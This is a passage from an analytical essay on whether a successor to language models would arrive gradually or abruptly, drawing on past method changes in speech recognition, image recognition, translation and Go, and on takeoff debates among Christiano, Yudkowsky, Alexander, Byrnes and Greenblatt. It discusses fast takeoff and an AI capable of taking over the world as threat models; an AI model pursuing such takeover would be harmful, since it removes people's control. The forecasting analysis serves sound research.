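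A successor less like language models would be harder for a leading lab to reproduce, since the lab would have fewer of the assets and less of the experience needed. At the extreme, the inventor of the brain-like learner Byrnes describes might need nothing from the leading labs until it came to running millions of copies.

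## What earlier changes of method inherited

AI researchers have already replaced the dominant method in speech recognition, image recognition, translation and the board game Go. The original papers record what each new method kept from the old one, what it dropped and how much better it performed.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognisers around 2010 had two main parts. A hidden Markov model (HMM) represented speech as a chain of states, each standing for a piece of a sound in its context, and held the probability of moving from one state to the next. The other part scored how well each slice of the recording, typically a hundredth of a second, matched each state. It used Gaussian mixtures, which describe how a state usually sounds as a sum of bell-shaped curves.

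Researchers replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network and kept the HMM. The two didn't fit together directly, because the network estimates the probability of a state given the sound, while the HMM needs the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

Since p(sound) is the same for every state, the recogniser only has to divide the network's output for each state by how common that state is. Suppose the network gives 0.4 to a state that makes up 10% of speech and 0.3 to one that makes up 1% (invented figures). The results are 4 and 30, so the rarer state is a much better match. After this division, the rest of the old system could work as before.

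The old system also supplied the labels. To train the network, developers had to know which state each slice of sound belonged to, but the human transcripts gave only the words. So they ran the old recogniser on each recording and its transcript, and it worked out the most likely state at each moment. The network was therefore learning from an older model's outputs, though the transcripts limited how wrong those outputs could be.

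Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, tested the combination on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded phone calls. The word-error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The old system was a strong baseline that used specially processed sound features and was trained to tell similar states apart. The new one was trained on more than 300 hours of speech and had over 9,000 states and up to nine hidden layers (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011, *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription*).

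An earlier version of the method had reduced errors by 16%. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, a 2013 talk by Seide, dates the method's first success to 2010 and puts the error reduction on Switchboard at over 40% by 2013, arguably the largest gain that any single technology had brought to speech recognition. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a number of research groups had strong results on large tasks by January 2013. The new component took about three years to go from first success to wide use, and the recognisers that used it still contained an HMM.

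### Image recognition

AlexNet, the convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, kept much less of the old method. Earlier programs measured edges and textures with formulas that people had designed, then trained a fairly simple classifier on the measurements. AlexNet learned directly from the pixels what to measure.

In the terms used for language models, AlexNet inherited data and infrastructure but no outputs, weights or components. Other researchers had already collected and labelled the ImageNet pictures, and the ImageNet competition had used them to compare older methods. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

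The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so it fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and 10.5 in 2012. Part of the lead came from averaging seven networks, but a single network had an error of only about 18%. Convolutional networks took over the competition within about two years.

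Convolutional networks and backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust their weights, both existed before 2012. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, says that backpropagation had disappointed its supporters in the 1980s. By 2012, researchers had far more labelled data and computing power. AlexNet's jump in accuracy was so large partly because both had built up before anyone used them together to train such a network at sufficient scale, which made the graphics cards a small example of a hardware overhang.

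### Machine translation

Neural networks entered translation as helpers. The dominant phrase-based systems learned from existing translations which phrases in one language correspond to which in another. They then assembled many candidate translations and gave each a score of the form

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

where each h rates one quality, such as how likely the phrase pairs are or how fluent the result sounds. Developers chose the weights w to get the best results on test sentences. A neural network could simply supply one more h, as *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes. If its ratings were useless, tuning would push its weight towards zero, so developers risked little by trying it. Others had used neural networks to rescore finished lists of candidates since at least 2006.

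In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) tested an LSTM network in two ways: translating by itself, and choosing among translations produced by a phrase-based system. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On an English-to-French test, the phrase-based system scored 33.3 and the network by itself scored 34.8. When the network chose among the phrase-based system's 1,000 best candidates, the score rose to 36.5, close to the best result then known.

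For a while, the hybrid was better than either part. In March 2015, *genCNN* added more than 1.33 BLEU points on average by reranking 1,000 candidates in a Chinese-to-English system. In December, *LSTM Neural Reordering Feature for Statistical Machine Translation* was still improving the old systems in this way, but its authors already planned to use their component in fully neural systems. A reranker can choose only from the candidates the old system produces, so the old system limited how good the hybrid's translations could be.

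Meanwhile, neural systems had caught up. Kyunghyun Cho told Communications of the ACM that at a 2015 translation workshop, in which he took part, Google's system for the first time did no better than the academic ones. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced that Google was replacing the phrase-based method it had used for ten years.

The replacement was a larger LSTM network with attention, which transformers soon overtook. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had people who spoke both languages rate translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The sentences, 500 for each language pair, came from Wikipedia and news sites.

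| Direction | Phrase-based system | Neural system | Human translators | Share of the gap to humans closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

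Google described this as a reduction of about 60% in translation errors, which seems to treat the human score as error-free. The new system closed between 25% and 49% of the gap to a perfect score of 6. Neither baseline is ideal, because the human translations scored only about 5 and the raters didn't always fully understand the sentences. The test used short, isolated sentences, so it didn't measure how well the system translated whole documents.

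The neural system dropped the phrase tables and the list of hand-chosen qualities but kept Google's collection of translated texts, which was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public collections for the same languages. It also split words into pieces using a method Google had developed for recognising Japanese and Korean speech. Google's TPU chips made the system practical to run. Translating about 6,000 sentences took 384 seconds on one TPU, 1,322 on ordinary processors and 3,028 on a GPU.

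This change would have seemed gradual to researchers and sudden to users. On the public English-to-French test, neural systems working alone rose from 34.8 in 2014 to 38.95 in 2016, passing the best phrase-based score of 37.0 on the way. Google's users saw none of the intermediate steps. In November 2016 the company switched eight language pairs, which accounted for over 35% of its translation requests, and Google's *Found in translation* claimed a bigger improvement from this single step than from the previous ten years combined. Other languages followed in 2017, starting with Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, according to Google's *Higher quality neural translations for a bunch more languages*. Gradual progress in research can reach the public suddenly if a company waits until the new method is clearly better and then replaces the whole system.

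### Go

In Go, the new method inherited none of the old one's examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict moves from thousands of human games, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, presented in October 2017, started with random moves and used no human games (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it learned. For any position, a network gives a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, a tree search guided by the network explores likely continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the program records the result z as +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then reduces

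loss = (z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …) + c × (sum of squared weights)

The first term improves the forecast of the winner. The second moves the network's choices towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the network then learns from that stronger search in the next round.

Self-play also avoids a problem that a weak learner would have in environments made for language models, where it might fail every attempt. In Go one side always wins, however badly both play, so even random games contain something to learn from.

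The program climbed from beginner to beyond the best human players in less than two days:

| Training time | AlphaGo Zero's play |
|---|---|
| Start | Random moves |
| 3 hours | Greedily captures stones, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Shows the fundamentals of attack, defence and territory |
| Within 24 hours | Beats a network of the same design trained on human moves |
| 36 hours | Outperforms the version that beat Lee Sedol |
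| 72 hours | Beats that version by 100 games to 0 |
| 40 days, with a larger network | Beats AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11 |

AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than a person gets. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days. If it played at a steady rate, it had played nearly 2.5 million by the time it surpassed the version that beat Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero still inherited a good deal. It kept a simplified form of tree search and ran on TPUs, though it needed only four for a match, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee. It also had the rules of Go, which let it simulate any game perfectly. Its network followed the best designs in image recognition, so it inherited from a neighbouring field as well as from its predecessor.

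DeepMind had also built a version that inherited more. AlphaGo Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games. It also kept "rollouts", fast games played to the end to estimate who is ahead, and features designed by people. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, so human examples did not prevent superhuman play. Its 89–11 defeat by AlphaGo Zero suggests that something it inherited limited its play. But the programs differed in several ways, so the match can't show whether the human games were the cause.

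A second comparison isolates the effect of human examples a little better. A network trained only on human moves was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. Imitating human games gave a stronger start but was a poor way to keep improving.

The 100–0 result makes the new training method look more important than it was. Elo points measure playing strength, and a lead of 200 means winning about 75% of games. In separate tests by Silver and colleagues, the newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. The gap between the 40-day AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee was 1,446 points. The test conditions differed, so one can't subtract these gains from the gap, but the network design clearly accounted for a large part of it. Silver and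 Hassabis nonetheless give most of the credit to the learning algorithm.

The benefit of learning without human games became clearest later. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind generalised the method into AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

### How the four cases compare

| Field | Inherited | Discarded | Measured improvement | From first useful result to dominance |
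|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Transcribed recordings, the old system's labels, the HMM | Gaussian mixtures | Word errors from 27.4% to 18.5% | About three years |
| Images | Labelled pictures, chips made for games | Hand-designed features | 15.3% error against 26.2% | About two years |
| Translation | Translated texts; at first the whole old system | Phrase tables | 58–87% of the gap to human translators closed | Two years from competitive neural systems to Google's switch; ten from early rescoring |
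| Go | Tree search, TPUs, network designs from image recognition | Human games, hand-designed features, rollouts | 100–0 | Already the strongest program when published |

In speech recognition and translation, a hybrid stage spread the change over years, but some steps were still large. Replacing one part of the old recogniser cut errors on Switchboard by 32%. AlexNet, which replaced the whole method, made 42% fewer errors than its closest rival. A successor to language models could also bring a large improvement while most of the system around it stays the same, if it replaces the part that was limiting the system's performance.

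The hybrids mattered more for timing. They gave researchers a reason to improve neural networks that could not yet recognise speech or translate well on their own. In translation, the hybrid period lasted about eight years, from the early rescoring work to the first competitive systems that worked alone. Anyone following the results could have seen the new method coming. There was much less warning of AlexNet, because convolutional networks had no similar role in the leading image programs.

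Inherited data did not make the change gradual either. The ImageNet pictures and Google's translated texts already existed when better methods of using them arrived, and both changes brought large improvements. Go is different because a program given the rules can produce unlimited practice games and score them without error. No simple set of rules could generate people's phone conversations or newspaper translations. A new paradigm could most safely discard the old one's data in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a checker can do what the rules do in Go.

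These four cases don't establish a general law. They are unusually well documented, partly because they succeeded so clearly. Methods that inherited just as much but never overtook anything left fewer papers, so the four cases can't show how often inheritance leads to success. They also aren't independent, since all four are stages in the rise of deep neural networks, and Sutskever co-wrote both the AlexNet paper and the 2014 translation paper. Finally, they concern narrow tasks with one accepted score, whereas a successor to language models would have to match them in programming, law, conversation and much else, and might do so at very different times.

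The most serious gap is that nobody can test how 2012 would have gone without ImageNet, whereas Touvron and colleagues could train their image transformer with and without a convolutional teacher. Translation partly fills this gap, because researchers can train both methods on different amounts of text. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn, 2017) found that neural systems were worse than phrase-based ones when they had little translated text, and better when they had plenty. If nobody had already gathered the large collections, the phrase-based systems would probably have stayed ahead for longer.

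## Whether inheritance makes the change smoother or more abrupt

People who argue about how abruptly the next paradigm will arrive tend to mean different things. Some mean a step, in which the best available capability suddenly rises by as much as the old trend would have delivered in years. Others mean faster progress with no single leap. A change can also be abrupt because hardly any time passes between the first good evidence for the successor and the day it overtakes the old paradigm. How abrupt a change seems also depends on who is observing it. When Google switched to neural translation in 2016, researchers had watched the new method improve for two years, but users saw the result all at once.

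Sudden jumps in AI ability are easy to confuse with fast but continuous progress. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still very steep. The article reviews a model by Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and far exceeds human ability within another year. Most people would call that change abrupt, even though the forecast contains no sudden jump.

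### An invented race

Suppose the incumbent scores 100 on some scale and gains 10 points a year, while a successor gains 40. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the successor starts at 0, it draws level when

40t = 100 + 10t

or after 3.3 years. If inherited assets let it start at 90, it draws level after four months.

In both cases, the best available score starts to rise by 40 points a year instead of 10, without a jump. But the first successor would give much more warning. After one year, anyone following it would have seen it go from 0 to 40 and could have predicted the crossing more than two years ahead. The second would take the lead before anyone had a year of results to extrapolate from.

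Existing datacentres can cause a real jump in capability. Suppose the incumbent paradigm's best system scores 100, while a small prototype of the new one scores 60 but gains 30 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A lab that already owns a cluster 1,000 times larger than the prototype's can add 90 points in one run. The best available score then rises from 100 to 150 within weeks, a gain that would have taken the incumbent five years.

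If the successor's developers had to wait for new datacentres, the prototype would gain the same 90 points slowly. It would gain about 18 points a year if its compute grew 4.1-fold a year, as compute for notable models has.

| Year | Incumbent | Successor that starts at 0 | Successor that starts at 90 | Prototype that waits for new datacentres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | 110 | 40 | 130 | 78 |
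| 2 | 120 | 80 | 170 | 97 |
| 3 | 130 | 120 | 210 | 115 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 250 | 134 |
| 5 | 150 | 200 | 290 | 152 |

The waiting prototype overtakes after about 4.8 years, at a score of 148, with no sudden jump and plenty of warning. The only difference from the one-run case is that the datacentres come after the method instead of before it.

Inherited knowledge can also hide how good the new method is. Busbridge and colleagues found that the advantage of a teacher fades in longer training runs. Suppose, in line with this, that distillation lifts the small prototype's score from 60 to 90 but adds nothing at full size. Between the two sizes, the new method then appears to gain 20 points per tenfold increase in size instead of 30. A lab comparing it with an incumbent that gains 25 would wrongly conclude that the new method scales worse.

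### Christiano's case for weaker versions first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an influential case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) He argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful, so people would already be using such systems and reacting to them. His test for gradual change is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would then average about 19% a year over four years before it reached 100% in one.

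He is not certain of this view, and gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A comment quoted in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* puts the chance at 40–50%, but nearly all of that is for scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow.

Part of Christiano's argument is that investors would in effect pay for all the intermediate steps to an AI that could take over the world. If a developer can raise some sum to train such an AI, he reasons, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for a less capable AI that could still transform the world.

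Inherited datacentres weaken this part of the argument, which is strongest when a method's growth depends on the money it earns. A successor to language models could run on machines that investors had already paid for, so its developers could skip the stages at which they would have had to show investors that it worked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, goes through the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors but denies that the precursors have a proportional effect. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and got 10% of its transactions.

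He also uses the example of a nuclear reactor. What matters there is the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is 0.999, a single neutron leads to

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) = 1,000

neutrons in total, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations and continues to grow. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI systems become good enough to improve themselves. The example is apt only if each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to find.

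Another of his objections fits a change of paradigm better. He says the slightly worse system may exist but not produce a result exciting enough for a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. This happens in the invented race, where the prototype scores 60 and attracts little interest until a lab gives it the whole cluster. Nobody would have built Christiano's weaker versions, though they would still be possible.

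The two also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery people have, yet can't do even a tenth of the work of building a reactor. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI useful, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky accepts that the two processes differ, but he thinks the example still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can bring a huge range of new abilities, and that developers could come across such a change too.

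### Alexander's case for an unbroken trend

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander observes that new paradigms have been useful when scaling up the old one stopped improving results. If language models reach that point, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try proposals they already have. He then expects one of the proposals to work and scaling to continue from where it stopped.

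This account explains why a successor would take over at about the incumbent's level, but it gives much less reason to expect progress to continue at the same rate afterwards. The old trend would continue only if the winning proposal were about as good as the incumbent at full size and then improved about as quickly. A lab that tries a neglected proposal on a cluster 1,000 times larger than any previously used for it could easily see a sudden jump in performance instead. When neural networks replaced the old component of speech recognisers, errors fell by about a third, a sharp break from the earlier trend.

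Alexander also estimates how long the wait might be, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that a state of affairs T years old will last at least t more years is

T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, which implies a 50% chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same rule gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

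The longer a new paradigm takes to arrive, the larger any step would be, because the hardware overhang would keep growing. At 4.1-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would be about 70 times bigger after three years and over 300,000 times bigger after nine, if growth could last that long.

### Byrnes's case for an abrupt change

Byrnes expects the opposite in *Foom & Doom 1*, but only for the brain-like learner that he thinks will come next. He guesses that training it to human level would take about a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, his reference point, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the learner would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Renting Nvidia B300s for that much training would cost around $40,000 at the price per chip-hour quoted earlier.

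He thinks one gaming card might be enough, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, ten chips would take about two months to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP. That is about four times as long as he expects, but the difference matters little to his argument.

Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, allows millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the transition to take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

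His reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation quickly produces a useful system, but one limited to what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to reach human understanding by itself. He thinks that whatever allowed it to get that far would take it further with hardly any extra research, because developers could then give it more neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before the system could do anything impressive.

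Language models make this early stage even less visible. They can already do a great deal, and a new paradigm will struggle to attract attention or money until it does something they can't. Byrnes also doubts that developers would release early versions. With such low computing costs, they wouldn't need the revenue, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

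### Can a brain-like learner use imitation?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that developers don't have to build the new learner in its pure form, since almost any paradigm allows them to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. They could train an early brain-like system with 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best available data, even though no brain learns that way. This would make the system useful earlier, while its new learning method was still crude. They might also combine it directly with language models, so that its first contributions would become part of the existing trend.

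Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. A language model trained on the same words learns to produce them in the same context. Byrnes thinks that building this reflex into Alice's brain would probably hinder her understanding. He accepts that predicting what Bob would say is helpful, but he objects to a system that automatically turns the prediction into its own behaviour.

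He also thinks a system that learns partly by imitation would probably be no better than a language model. If so, such a system wouldn't count against his forecast, which starts only when the new paradigm does impressive things that language models cannot.

Greenblatt doesn't accept that language models only repeat what they have seen, because training on random code repositories makes them better in all kinds of other contexts. He thinks the important question is whether developers can find some way to use imitation data, even one that wouldn't work with the brain's own algorithm unchanged.

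For successors close to the transformer, the evidence strongly supports Greenblatt's view. State-space and diffusion models can learn from the text used to train transformers, from transformers' outputs and even from their weights. There is no such evidence for a brain-like learner, because nobody has built one. Go offers some support for both views. A network trained on human moves was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, overtook it within a day.

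### What Go suggests about the human range

The same discussion also covered how quickly a system moves from the level of a skilled person to far beyond the best. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human but very little more to make strongly superhuman.

Greenblatt pointed out that Go and chess programs as a whole took many years to move through the human range, and that programs using human examples and rules of thumb got fairly close to the best players. He also tried to work out how much "very little more" would be. He placed a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, which leaves 5.5 to cover. If each tenfold increase in compute adds g standard deviations, the extra compute needed is a factor of

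10^(5.5/g)

| Gain per tenfold compute (g) | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|
| 4, his upper estimate for AlphaZero | 24x |
| 2, his lower estimate for AlphaZero | 560x |
| 1.2, his expectation for AI around the level of top humans | 38,000x |

Greenblatt gives a rounder range of 30x to 300x for AlphaZero. His estimate relies partly on how fast AlphaGo Zero improved within a single training run, which he warns can make progress look faster than it was.

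Even a 300-fold increase is large for a developer who has to buy the chips, but it might take only weeks for one who tested the idea on 100 chips and can then use 30,000 that already exist. Greenblatt thinks compute could be a bottleneck, but he largely concedes this point, saying that scaling up would be quick if the big datacentres for language models were "still just lying around". For a 38,000-fold increase, though, even the largest cluster would be too small, and the developer would have to wait for new hardware or better algorithms.

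Byrnes then suggested another analogy, which he called imperfect. Language models would be like the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were already within the human range, and the new paradigm would be like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that this comparison supports a different story from the one in *Foom & Doom 1*. It implies that language models would first do a substantial share of human work, and that the new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. The change would still be fast, but it would be obvious to everyone.

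### What could slow the last steps

Byrnes challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that would let the new paradigm do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. The new paradigm would also inherit work from neuroscience, which by his count has produced about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He argues that once researchers understood the general outline, they could use these papers to fill in the remaining tricks.

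Greenblatt thinks the bottleneck could be efficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and he expects researchers to take a good while to bring that down. He thinks it's possible but unlikely that the neuroscience literature would let them get everything working at once. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

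A 1,000-fold improvement would take three years at tenfold a year, which is Ho's guess for software progress in general, and 26 years at 30% a year.

The lower rate comes from Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold saving since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer and the corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

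Byrnes takes the short list of gains as a sign that developers quickly get close to the best a method can do with the data and hardware they have, so he does not conclude that a successor would need decades. Two of the other sources of progress, better data and larger scale, would hardly apply to a learner that didn't depend on training data and needed little compute. Small training runs would also let researchers try ideas faster.

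He calls this fairly weak evidence either way. The first version of his post put the saving at three- to fivefold, but he raised the estimate after readers objected. One of them listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the study he relied on had not tested.

In the same post, Byrnes quotes Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. In 2018, Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017 and a big budget, could nearly match the state of the art in much of machine learning within three years. That is 60 person-years, not far above Byrnes's upper figure of 30. If Christiano was right, the hard part of the progress between 1990 and 2017 was mostly building things that a new paradigm could inherit.

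### All or nothing?

Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that are useful separately, because evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful. On this view, if the algorithm took 20 innovations, researchers who had found a few might have a weak or very expensive general AI, and would still need a long time to find the rest.

Byrnes replied that a system with parts missing might well work, but it wouldn't do anything that language models can't. He also doubts that developers could improve language models by adding pieces of the brain's design. He thinks the cortex is the essential component, and that AI researchers already know the other useful ones, such as learning from the difference between expected and actual rewards.

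A third participant suggested that the order of discovery matters. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position, even though evolution produced it through a series of simpler brains that worked.

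This disagreement matters more for inheritance than the one about neuroscience papers, because hybrids can spread the change over years only if the parts are useful separately.

### Would language models find the successor?

Byrnes disagrees with a common reply to his argument, which is that language models would discover the next paradigm themselves, making it part of a continuous process in which AI improves AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects language models to help with research in the way that software libraries and online archives do. He adds that his concern is with what happens after the new paradigm arrives, whether language models or people discover it.

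He wrote this in June 2025, and language models have since become much better at writing and running experiments, so the comparison with a software library now looks too modest. But running experiments is different from coming up with a new paradigm. AlphaEvolve could measure whether a kernel had become faster, whereas a promising paradigm may at first score badly on every existing test.

Even if people still had the idea, AI researchers would be an asset that no earlier paradigm inherited. They could write the new kernels, tune the training settings and adapt old datasets. How much time this saved would depend on the training runs. Suppose a successor needs 18 months of researchers' work and 6 months of waiting for runs to finish, again with invented figures. If AI does the research work ten times faster, the total falls from 24 months to

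18/10 + 6 = 7.8 months

If the runs take only one month in all, as they might for a learner that needs little compute, the total falls from 19 months to 2.8 months. Automated research would therefore speed up Byrnes's kind of successor the most, although he gives such automation only a small role.

One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical about automated research in general. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gains to changes that help more at larger scale. The reader takes this as a sign that automated researchers would soon reach a limit without more compute, which would slow takeoff. The limit might matter less at first for a new paradigm, since the large clusters would already exist.

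The incumbent also benefits from automated research. Suppose automated research raises the incumbent's gain in the invented race from 10 points a year to 30 and leaves the successor's at 40. The successor that starts at 90 then takes a year to catch up instead of four months, and the one that starts at 0 takes ten years instead of 3.3. If automation instead triples both original rates, they catch up after about six weeks and 13 months.

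Automation would probably favour transformers early on, because today's models contain much less knowledge about the alternatives. Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax". As the gap shrank, a successor that had seemed stuck could start improving quickly.

### How the assets combine

Successors that inherit data, outputs or weights tend to skip the stage at which they are obviously worse than the incumbent. A converted transformer, for example, starts out close to the original. This removes the warning that a slow climb would have given, and if the new method improves faster than the old one, progress speeds up almost immediately. Inheritance doesn't by itself cause a sudden jump in capability, because most of the capability already existed in the old system.

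Hybrids usually make the change more gradual. In the Kimi models, recurrent layers took over most of attention's role, but no single date marks the switch. Each version was a product that had to compete with ordinary transformers, so outsiders could follow the progress. The change is more abrupt when the new part replaces a component that was limiting the whole system, as in speech recognition.

Existing compute, by contrast, makes the change more abrupt, because it lets a developer scale up through many sizes in a few weeks. Test runs at intermediate sizes would still show the developer what was coming, but they would give outsiders little warning unless the developer published the results.

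The balance between these effects depends on the kind of successor. Almost any successor can use existing compute, which makes the change more abrupt, but the assets that make it smoother are available mainly to successors that resemble the transformer.

So a successor close to the transformer would probably arrive without much of a jump in capability, though perhaps with only a few months' warning. One very different from the transformer could take longer to become useful and then improve very quickly. Byrnes's learner is an unusual case because its jump would come from the learning method, and existing hardware would only determine how widely the effects spread in the first weeks.

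Cheap compute also makes surprises possible outside the leading labs. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* put the compute of a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. At the late-2026 rental price used earlier, the same compute would cost about $600,000, so by that measure the fall has not started. Many companies and universities could still afford that, and they would not have to tell anyone.

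### What would count against each view

Each forecast depends on an assumption that experience could contradict.

| Forecast | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: weaker versions come first and matter | Slightly worse systems are nearly as useful, and someone pays to build them | A method with no practical use beats the incumbent after one large increase in compute |
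| Greenblatt: early versions mix with the old paradigm | The new learner benefits from imitation or from working with language models | Developers keep failing to combine the two, and then the new learner succeeds without help |
| Alexander: the trend continues | Labs switch when language models stall, and the successor improves at a similar rate | A successor overtakes while language models are still improving, or then improves several times faster |
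| Byrnes: a sudden rise with little warning | The learner needs little compute or imitation, and its last missing pieces are quick to find | A brain-like system does impressive new things but stays below top experts through hundreds of person-years of work |

Byrnes forecasts that a brain-like learner will look unimportant until it does something impressive. Such learners would also look unimportant if none were ever going to work, so a lack of visible progress can't be used to distinguish the two cases, and evidence against his forecast would arrive late.

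Greenblatt's view is easier to check in advance. If researchers find a partial version of a new learning method that improves a language model, or that is more useful alongside one, at least one gradual route exists. Developers could also test prototypes at several sizes, with and without inherited knowledge. The runs without it would show how fast the new method improves with compute, which can be hard to see in a distilled prototype. They would also give some idea of what a single run on a full cluster might produce.
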